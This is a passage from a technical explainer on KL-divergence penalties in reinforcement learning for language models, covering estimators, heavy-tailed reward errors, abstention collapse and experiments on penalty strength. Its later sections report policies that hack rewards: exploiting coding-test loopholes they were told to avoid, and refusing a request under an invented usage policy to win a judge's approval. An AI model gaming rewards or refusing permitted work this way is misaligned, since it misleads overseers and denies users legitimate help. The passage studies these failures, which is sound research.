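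The incentive to reach the optimum also shrinks as β decreases. On the easy prompt, a policy that always exploits has a divergence of 5.4 nats from π*. By Dymetman's identity, its objective is 0.11 points below the best possible value at β = 0.02, but only 0.005 points below it at β = 0.001. Sampling noise could easily hide the smaller gap.

### Why training may miss the optimum

The derivation assumes that every probability can be adjusted freely. This isn't possible in a real model because the probabilities depend on shared weights, as in the multiplication experiment. Dymetman also points out that the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy at all.

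His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot reliably copy the first symbol into the third position. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered reference model would have given about half its probability to the other six valid sequences.

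Dymetman then conditioned the policy on both earlier symbols, which allowed it to represent the optimum. Gradient training from the reference model still collapsed when β was small, because the policy concentrated on a few valid sequences before getting near the target. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. In this toy model at least, lowering β gradually is safer than starting with a small value.

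*ARMOR* (2026) also reports collapse under the usual penalty and attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. In that direction, the penalty for dropping valid kinds of reasoning is small if the policy keeps shortcuts that the reference model already uses. At the exact optimum, a policy could not drop valid reasoning in favour of shortcuts that earn the same reward. The explanation therefore applies only to training that stops short of the optimum, or to shortcuts that earn more than valid reasoning.

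### Errors that are occasionally enormous

The formula fails for some rewards without an upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. If the reference model's rewards have such a distribution, Z is infinite at every β and the penalised objective has no maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. This policy gives a small probability to responses with extreme scores and otherwise almost matches the reference model.

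For example, suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³ (a power law) or e^(−t) (a light-tailed exponential distribution). In each row of the table, the new policy scores above t with probability 10/t. This raises the average score by about 15 points under the power law and about 10 under the exponential.

| Score threshold t | Probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
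|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Under the power law, the same gain requires almost no KL divergence as the extreme responses become rarer and their scores higher. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model in all but one response in 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change, so nearly all of the gain comes from scoring errors. This holds even if the errors depend on the true reward.

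The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still improve the true reward. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or hold it at a target by adjusting β.

It cannot happen when the reward has an upper limit, as in right-or-wrong grading, but the exploit on the hard prompt above does not need a heavy tail. The researchers also tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They then searched for token sequences that scored unusually well. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03 points. They did not search every sequence, so rarer and more extreme errors may exist.

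For light-tailed errors, they prove a much more hopeful result: the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that the true reward has no upper limit and that the errors are independent of it. Independence is a strong assumption, because an exploit is a kind of response on which the scorer makes a particular error.

Selecting for high scores can fail to find the best responses even if the scorer's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is accurate except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise the average true reward above about 1, even though much better responses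 exist.

### Penalties that rise faster with rarity

Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

The average is over the policy's responses. For the three power-law policies in the table above, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so it rises while the KL divergence falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantity's average under the policy differs from its average under the reference model by at most √(χ² × variance), where the variance is taken under the reference model. If this variance is finite for scoring errors, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence cannot gain much from them.

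This penalty would also limit the exploit on the hard prompt. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy would exploit 2.3% of the time instead of nearly always. But it would also produce a correct solution that started at 0.09% only 2.3% of the time, because the penalty depends on how rare a response was at the start, not on whether it is correct or an exploit. Developers who dropped the KL penalty to let models move far from their starting point would have more reason to object to this one.

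Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use chi-squared regularisation to learn from a fixed set of human preferences. They prove that their method competes with the best policy that the data cover well, and that it is never much worse than the reference model. The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose between two responses, true rewards within a fixed range, and comparisons drawn from the reference model. It therefore covers errors caused by limited data, but not bad behaviour that the labellers prefer.

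Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption: that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c under the reference policy. If we measure gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √(1 − c²) · √χ² ) / c

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated error, then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the error's contribution. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The penalty therefore grows as the correlation weakens, from 0.44 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.87 at 0.5. The bound applies to the average over everything the policy does,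 so the policy could still exploit a few hard prompts while its average true reward improves.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A small change in how a car accelerates may eventually produce very different traffic, which a comparison of individual actions can miss. The distinction matters less for a single written answer, because the answer's probability already reflects every token choice. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training, occupancy penalties gave better true rewards than penalties on actions. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties. The method requires an extra network to estimate the divergence.

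*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a logarithmic version of chi-squared at order 2. It proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem excludes power laws like the one above, and it does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

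They tested the idea with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute values of the training scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept the original signs. Under a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed while the training score kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluation score generally rose and then levelled off. They found a similar pattern when they trained another model to attack a reward model directly with unusual token sequences.

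However, all these comparisons used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. The penalty in the Rényi runs was therefore at least as large for the same change in the policy, and a larger penalty may explain some of their advantage.

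## How the penalty is computed and how it can fail

The formula for the optimal policy assumes the trainer penalises the true KL divergence. That divergence is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 responses of 1,000 tokens. Trainers therefore estimate it from the tokens the policy samples. GRPO's usual estimate has the right average value but the wrong gradient, and it can cause loss spikes. Even a correctly computed penalty can lose nearly all its effect once a policy has collapsed.

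### Three estimators

For each sampled token, the trainer knows its probability under the policy, π, and under the reference model, π_ref. With w = π_ref/π, the common estimators are

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition, but a single k1 value can be negative, which the divergence cannot. k2 is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the divergence. k3 is also never negative, and its average equals the divergence because w averages to 1 over the policy's samples.

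Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and training has reduced the policy's probability for that token to 0.00001. Then w is 10,000, k1 is −9.2, k2 is 42 and k3 is about 9,990.

k3 has a reputation for low noise, but it deserves this only when the two models are similar. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, estimated the divergence between two bell curves, one much narrower than the other. The true value was 1.13. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k1 gave 1.13 every time, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. The average of k3 depended on extreme values so rare that 10,000 samples missed most of them.

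Trainers can reduce noise in the KL estimate by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token, so only the preceding text is sampled. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used this method in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* to fine-tune models to control sentiment. It made training more stable and more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

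### In the reward or in the loss

PPO usually subtracts β · k1 from each token's reward before it computes advantages. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that GRPO computes advantages from the task reward alone and adds β · k3 to the loss. A KL estimate in the reward is a fixed number that multiplies ∇ log π. When the estimate is in the loss, the optimiser differentiates it, so the penalty's gradient depends on the estimate's slope rather than its value.

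The true gradient of the KL divergence is

E[ log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π ]

The multiplier is k1, so putting k1 in the reward gives the right gradient. In the loss, the three estimators have these gradients:

∇k1 = ∇ log π

∇k2 = log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π

∇k3 = (1 − w) · ∇ log π

The gradient of k1 does not depend on the reference model, so adding β · k1 to the loss is the same as subtracting β from every advantage, which only shifts the baseline. On fresh samples this has no effect on average, but it adds noise. Using k2 in the loss gives the right multiplier, while k3 gives nearly the right one only when w is close to 1.

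A correct penalty should make the example token more likely, because the policy gives it too little probability. The table shows what each method does when the policy samples that token. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics problems with fresh samples.

| Method | Push on the example token, before multiplying by β | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
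|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | up, 9.2 | stable |
| k2 in the loss | up, 9.2 | not tested |
| k3 in the loss | up, 9,999 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | down, 1 | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | down, 9,990 | collapsed |

The bottom row probably explains the collapse. Because k3 is never negative, subtracting it from the reward penalises the policy for sampling any token whose probability has changed, even one that has become too rare. The penalty makes that token rarer still, which increases the next penalty.

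With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β that Shah and colleagues tried. In Liu and colleagues' runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, putting k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from using no penalty. Their 7-billion-parameter model eventually drifted further from the reference model with k1 in the loss than with no penalty.

k3 in the loss is too weak against tokens that training has made much more common, which is a problem if the penalty is meant to restrain an exploit. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.9. The correct multiplier is log 900, or 6.8, but k3's is 0.999, and it can never exceed 1. At β = 0.04 the push against the token is therefore at most 0.04, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1.

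Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss at β = 0.5. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model and its rewards varied less. With k3, the larger model sometimes had higher reward and accuracy early in training, as one might expect from a looser constraint. Their β was more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary runs.

The average of k3's gradient over fresh samples is −Σ π_ref · ∇ log π, the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). GRPO with k3 therefore moves towards a different optimum from the one derived in the previous section. For a single choice, options with equal rewards still keep their original proportions at this optimum, but options with lower rewards keep much more of their probability than they would at the earlier one.

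Even k2 in the loss is not fully equivalent to k1 in the reward when trainers apply it token by token. Liu and colleagues' proof treats a whole response as one action. Suppose an ordinary opening word commits the policy to a continuation that the reference model would almost never write. With k1 in the reward, the opening word can be penalised for the later divergence, whereas a token-level loss penalises it only for its own probability. Shah and colleagues therefore consider k1 in the reward the only correct method they tested. It also gave better results than the biased methods on mathematics and on science questions unlike the training problems.

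GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes problems whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss. If the penalty is in the reward and all responses earn the same task reward, the division turns tiny differences in divergence into full-sized advantages, as it did with tiny differences in length in the earlier experiments. If the penalty is in the loss, the division rescales the reward but not the penalty. With one success among eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33, so β = 0.04 has the effect of β = 0.013 on the original reward scale. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids both problems.

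### When the penalty causes the spike

With k3 in the loss and β = 0.04, the example token's gradient has a multiplier of 400. The penalty also adds 400 to the token's loss, which raises the average loss over a 1,000-token response by 0.4. If the policy's probability for the token had fallen to one in 100 million, the penalty would raise that average by 400.

On fresh samples, the policy would choose the example token only once in 100,000 opportunities, which may be why k3 in the loss was stable in Shah and colleagues' runs. Such tokens are more common in stale samples. If the token had a probability of 0.0001 when the policy sampled it and has 0.00001 now, it appears in the batch ten times as often as the current policy would choose it, with the same very large multiplier each time.

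*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later DeepSeek model, blames these multipliers for noisy updates that gradually degrade the policy's samples and destabilise training. Its remedy is to multiply k3 by the importance ratio ρ, which is 0.1 in this example. The ratio depends on the current weights, so the optimiser differentiates it too, and the extra terms cancel:

∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π

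The multiplier falls from 9,999 to 0.92. The result is the correct token-level gradient, including on fresh samples, where ρ is 1. If ρ is treated as a fixed number, the large terms no longer cancel and the multiplier is about 1,000. The correct version still adds 999 · β to the token's plotted loss, so the loss can spike even when the update is small.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another option, k3+, which has k3's value but k2's gradient. This removes the very large multiplier. The gradient is still biased on stale samples, though usually less so than with k1 or k3.

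Liu and colleagues propose applying both the importance ratio and clipping to the penalty. Their simpler version first combines the penalty with the reward, so the ratio and clipping apply to both. Their other version clips the penalty separately, but the printed formula clips in the wrong direction. If a token is already too common and its ratio rises above 1.2, the formula stops pushing its probability back down.

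Clipping matters because importance ratios can add noise. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports tests in which a model of about a billion parameters took 32 updates from each batch. Accuracy was 48–49% when the trainer did not correct for stale samples, 46–48% with unclipped ratios, 52–54% with clipped ratios, and 53% with fresh samples. The experiment applied the ratios to the reward term, so it is only indirect evidence about the penalty.

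*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports the clearest measurements of gradient spikes, in models that generate text by refining many positions at once. The k3 estimator produced severe spikes, while k2 kept the gradient norm steady. With k1, the estimated divergence became negative and the gradient norm grew uncontrollably. These estimates used the probability of the whole response, so their probability ratios could be far more extreme than single-token ratios.

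### How the penalty loses its force

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a different failure, which occurs even when the trainer uses the correct gradient. They trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

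m = q − λ(1 − q)

With λ = 4.5, answering is worthwhile only when q is above 82%. The researchers intended the scoring to discourage confident guesses, and it was exactly what they wanted to maximise, so this is not reward hacking.

Suppose the policy answers with probability p, and z is the corresponding logit, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reference model's logit is z₀, the penalised objective changes with z at the rate

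p(1 − p) · [ m − β(z − z₀) ]

The bracket contains a reward term and a penalty term. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never answers.

For example, if the reference model answers 88% of the time and β = 0.01, the pull back towards answering is 0.005 when the policy answers half the time. When the policy answers only one in 100,000 questions, its logit is almost seven times as far from the reference model's, but the pull is about 3,700 times weaker. An entropy bonus would not help, because its gradient contains the same factor.

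The failure comes from shared weights, as in the multiplication experiment. With a separate logit for each question, the policy would still settle close to the right decision on each one. In the language-model runs, 80% of the training questions were hard (the model answered them correctly only 15–35% of the time) and the rest were easy (it answered them correctly at least 90% of the time). At accuracies of 25% and 95%, answering loses 3.1 points on average on a hard question and gains 0.7 on an easy one. Because hard questions are also four times as common, the push towards abstaining is about 17 times as strong as the push towards answering. Training therefore lowers the probability of answering on all questions before the policy learns to tell hard ones from easy ones.

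The KL penalty does little to prevent a model from learning to abstain on every question. A policy that always abstains diverges by only 2.1 nats from a reference model that answers 88% of the time. Lambert describes a gradual rise in KL to between 2 and 5 as a sign of a healthy run, so the problem might not be visible on a KL chart.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three random seeds. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read the answer probability exactly. On 500 held-out questions the model knew well, the median answer probability fell from nearly 100% to 0.8% or less within ten updates. By step 8,000, it was 0.002% or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

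At the end of training, the reward gradient had a norm of 0 and the penalty's gradient on the answer-or-refuse choice had a norm below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median answer probability stayed at 100%, and the reward gradient had a norm of 108 at the same step. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse and that the model had not simply forgotten the answers.

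A single run with Qwen2.5-7B started with a median answer probability of about 56%. It collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 updates and then recovered, ending with a median of 100% and a mean of 65%. The loss of gradient can therefore be temporary, but a developer watching the run would have had little reason to expect a recovery.

GRPO would also change the scoring rule. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The policy then learns to answer whenever it is right more than 50% of the time, instead of more than 82%.

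### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues' repair is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. The score is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below 82%. The average score changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), which pushes the reported confidence towards the true accuracy and has no factor that vanishes when the model is overcautious.

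The 2Y term is necessary because, without it, training could improve the score on hard questions by making the answers worse. A model that correctly reports how often it is right would score 0.79 on average when it is right 30% of the time, but 1 when it is always wrong.

| Model | Stage | Coverage (share of questions answered) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three seeds | Start | 47% | 43% |
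| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three seeds | End | 78–81% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one seed | End | 98% | 94% |

The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the results do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. The experiments covered only short factual questions and one model family, with question mixtures chosen to meet the conditions for collapse.

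Another possible remedy is to change the direction of the divergence. The gradient of forward KL with respect to z is p − p₀, where p₀ is the reference model's answer probability. If p₀ is 88%, the pull approaches 0.88 · β instead of disappearing as the policy stops answering.

GRPO's k3 loss has this gradient on average, but sampling makes it unreliable. When the policy answers only one question in 100,000, almost all of the pull comes from that one answer, whose gradient is multiplied by about 88,000. The correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* would remove this spike, but also the lasting pull. A trainer could keep the pull without the spike by calculating forward KL exactly from both models' probabilities of answering and refusing. Che and colleagues' language-model runs used only reverse KL, the usual direction.

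### Switching the penalty on after a collapse

These results suggest that adding the usual KL penalty after a collapse would rarely restore the lost behaviour. If the policy answers once in 100,000 questions, a batch of 2,048 responses has a 2% chance of containing an answer. In all other batches, every response starts with the same refusal and incurs the same penalty for it, so subtracting the baseline cancels that penalty.

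Making β much larger is not practical. To restore the penalty's pull on the policy to what it was when the policy answered half the time, β would have to rise from 0.01 to about 37. A penalty that large would overwhelm the reward wherever the policy still had useful alternatives.

The penalty could still change the wording of the policy's refusals or exploits, because those tokens appear in the samples. The measured divergence might then fall without performance recovering, as it did in Mukherjee's run of random digits.

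This is a prediction from the gradients, since none of these experiments added a penalty after a collapse. It applies most strongly to behaviour that has almost disappeared. If the policy still answered 5% of the time, p(1 − p) would be about a fifth of its maximum, and the penalty could still work. After a complete collapse, a developer would do better to apply the penalty from an earlier checkpoint where the lost behaviour is still common.

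## What happens when the strength of the penalty is varied

The formula for the optimal policy predicts that a KL penalty of ordinary strength will slow an exploit without stopping it. Researchers can test this by varying only β between training runs. In the experiments published so far, a larger β rarely prevented hacking, but two projects found that removing the penalty was enough to make training break down.

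Values of β are hard to compare across papers because β sets the penalty in reward points per nat, and reward scales differ. A penalty of 0.1 points per nat is much heavier when the best response scores 1 point than when it scores 9. GRPO's normalisation and the choice of KL estimator also change the penalty's effective strength, so comparisons within a single paper are safer.

### Raising β against a scorer with flaws

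*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a judge model. The researchers used scores from 0 to 9 given by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the true reward, and trained smaller judges to predict them. One of these judges, based on Qwen3-14B, supplied the proxy reward for training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. On a fixed test set, this judge's scores agreed closely with those of gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a check before training would have found little wrong with it.

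The researchers set the penalty strength, β, to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from gpt-oss-120b showed similar reward hacking at every value. The paper also says that policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was above 0.01. This is probably a mistake for "below", since a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach. If so, the strongest penalties limited the proxy reward but still did not protect the true reward.

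The scale of the scores may explain why even β = 0.1 was too weak. At that β, the four points gained by an exploit that raises the score from 5 to 9 would offset the penalty on 40 nats of divergence. If the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, GRPO's division by that standard deviation halves the effective β, and the same gain offsets the penalty on 80 nats. GRPO's usual KL estimator, k3, would weaken the penalty further.

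The true reward model, gpt-oss-120b, can itself be hacked. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b rated the results highly, even though the Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. The β experiment may therefore understate the hacking, but it is unlikely to have shown hacking at all five values of β if none had occurred.

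Tasks scored by program gave a similar result. Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The system prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most of these values, though in one run Olmo-32B learned to hack and then stopped. The researchers also trained Olmo-32B with β up to 0.1 and varied how they described the hacks. Policies learned to hack faster at lower β, and hacking was most consistent when β was low and the description was in detailed English. The penalty also seemed to affect whether the policies' written reasoning mentioned the hacks.

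These conditions made it hard for the penalty to prevent hacking. The researchers had removed problems that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, so honest solutions were probably rare. The reference model presumably saw the same description of the hacks, which would make it more likely to hack and so reduce the policy's penalty for hacking. If the reference model hacked 1% of the time, a complete switch to hacking would produce a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The penalty would then be 0.09 points at β = 0.02 and 0.46 points at β = 0.1, while passing the tests earned 4 points. Normalisation could raise these penalties by a factor of up to about 2.5, but they would still be much smaller than the reward for passing.

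Removing the penalty did not guarantee hacking either. In another experiment, Golechha and colleagues left the hacks out of the prompt and instead taught the models about them beforehand through synthetic documents. With β = 0, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The penalty seems to have mattered less than whether a policy came across the exploit often enough to learn it.

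Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a confidence reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems, rewarding it for confidence in its own tokens. Without a KL penalty, four versions of this reward cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Under one of them, accuracy on new problems had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 reduced the collapse only moderately. Changing the reward had a much larger effect than changing β. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded passing test cases, also ran without a penalty, but its responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens and its accuracy rose to 15.4% by step 100.

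### The penalty as early stopping

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on preference labels from this model, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies with PPO and recorded how the gold reward changed with the KL divergence from the starting policy.

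With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve rises, peaks and falls. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, and the curve returns to its starting height at log d = a/b. The second distance is therefore e, or about 2.7, times the first, which means a KL divergence 7.4 times as large. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the updates. A policy whose gold reward peaked after 1,000 updates would lose the whole gain by about update 2,700.

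In one set of runs, the researchers varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Penalised runs had no higher gold reward than unpenalised runs at the same divergence, so the penalty did not steer the policy towards real improvements. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done.

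Penalised policies earned more proxy reward at a given divergence, presumably because the penalty discouraged changes that increased divergence without raising the score. But Gao and colleagues found no measurable matching gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards widened. They therefore set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They also warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

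Early stopping has some value because a policy keeps most of its gains if training stops near the peak in true reward. However, choosing β so that a run settles near that peak requires measuring the true reward, and a developer could use the same measurement to decide when to stop a run without a penalty.

Lambert disagrees, writing in a chapter of his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. The chapter gives no data for this, so the measurements by Gao and colleagues are better evidence. A newer experiment also fits their account. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising β kept a one-billion-parameter summarisation model closer to its starting point and limited its exploration. The paper explains this by saying that the penalty controls how far the policy moves and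 applies equally in every direction, including those where the reward model is accurate.

In an early experiment, reported in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With an exact check as the reward and no KL penalty (β = 0), accuracy kept improving. With a trained reward model and no restriction on the policy, performance soon fell to zero, while the reward model gave high scores to many wrong answers, including 3.3 for one that reached 22 when the target was 24. Since training with the exact check worked well without a penalty, the reward model probably caused the collapse.

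The researchers could not find a useful β for the reward model, because a strong penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weaker one let its performance fall. They then tried deducting 40 points for any response containing a token outside the reference model's most likely choices, defined as the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability. The policy could still change the proportions among tokens within that set by any amount. Accuracy improved for 2,500 steps before dropping below its starting level, so the restriction delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

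### Runs that broke down without a penalty

The case for keeping a small penalty is that it can prevent part of the reward from collapsing. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and video, to answer questions about the layout of rooms. In some runs, part of the reward depended on putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. This format reward collapsed without a penalty (β = 0) but not with β = 0.0001.

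The evidence for this reward collapse is one pair of curves for the format reward, so it does not show what happened to accuracy at β = 0. Liao and colleagues say the effect may be specific to their task.

The same small penalty, a β of 0.0001, seems to have prevented the breakdown in this project, but it did not prevent hacking. Some policies that were supposed to describe the video before answering left the description out and still passed the format check. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it with extra empty tags.

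*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports a larger effect in a much smaller model. A two-layer transformer, trained from scratch, had to output sequences made up of two symbols and earned a reward only if every symbol was right. At the start of training, a random seven-symbol sequence has a 1 in 128 chance of being correct, so only about 6% of groups of eight sequences contain a correct one. For ten symbols, the figure is 0.8%. The table gives the average error of GRPO over 20 seeds, with β at 0.04 and at 0.

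| Sequence length | Error with the penalty | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Without the penalty, the error rose during training instead of falling. The penalty measured the distance from the policy that had sampled the current batch, not from a starting model, which would have been useless as a guide because it contained no information about the task. Because the sampling policy changes with every batch, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes. Clipping has a similar purpose.

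Another of Kaddour's experiments suggests how the penalty helped. It excluded from the loss every group whose responses all earned the same reward, which raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7% even though these groups have zero advantages. Once the first update on a batch has moved the policy, the penalty on these groups pulls it back towards the policy that sampled them. When successes are rare, these groups make up most of the batch.

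This penalty seems to be needed because the trainer reuses batches. With only one update per batch, the policy has not yet changed when the trainer computes the gradient, so the penalty has no effect. GRPO still reached an error of 4.3% with one pass over each batch. With more passes, the error varied erratically (37.6% for two, 6.3% for four and 1.1% for sixteen), so batch reuse does not fully explain why the penalty is needed.

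In a third project, *Where to Look* (2026), a stronger penalty reduced the damage done by training but did not prevent it. Models had to explore a scene until they reached a given viewpoint. A model trained on example solutions succeeded 24.8% of the time. After further training with a single-turn version of GRPO, it succeeded 15.0% of the time at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01, and it also became worse at judging when to stop. The stronger penalty helped only because it kept the policy closer to the model from before GRPO, which performed better than either of the further-trained versions.

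### Why a penalty can prevent breakdown and not hacking

The equation from the experiments on abstention helps to explain the difference. Let p be the probability of one kind of response, z its log-odds, z₀ the same log-odds in the reference model, and m the average reward that this kind of response earns above the alternative. With a learning rate η, each update changes z by about

η · p(1 − p) · [ m − β(z − z₀) ]

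An exploit that succeeds where honest attempts fail has a large positive m, and its log-odds rise until z − z₀ equals m/β. At ordinary values of β, the policy then uses the exploit almost every time, as the earlier formula for the optimal policy implies.

Suppose the reward favours neither kind of response, so m is zero on average but sampling noise makes it positive in some batches and negative in others. Without a penalty, the log-odds drift freely, and after 10,000 independent pushes of equal size they will typically be about 100 pushes from where they started. A penalty limits this drift because its pull grows as the policy moves away. A β far too low to outweigh an exploit can be high enough here, because neither response has an average reward advantage for the penalty to outweigh.

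However, the pull needs on the order of 1/(η · β · p(1 − p)) updates to undo a drift. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, that is 1,000 updates at β = 0.04, but 400,000 at β = 0.0001. The simple account is therefore plausible for ordinary penalties but cannot explain the result of Liao and colleagues.

The k3 estimator might explain how a KL penalty with a coefficient as small as β = 0.0001 could have an effect. It pushes very hard on tokens that have become much rarer. At this β, the push is negligible until the policy has made a token about 10,000 times rarer, at which point it is as large as a typical advantage. The penalty could then have stopped the policy from eliminating a required tag altogether, provided the policy still sampled the tag occasionally. Adam could also have amplified the penalty's effect. If every response in a batch misses the format and the advantages are all zero, the penalty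 supplies the only gradient, and Adam's rescaling can eventually turn even a tiny gradient into steps of ordinary size. Nobody has tested either explanation.

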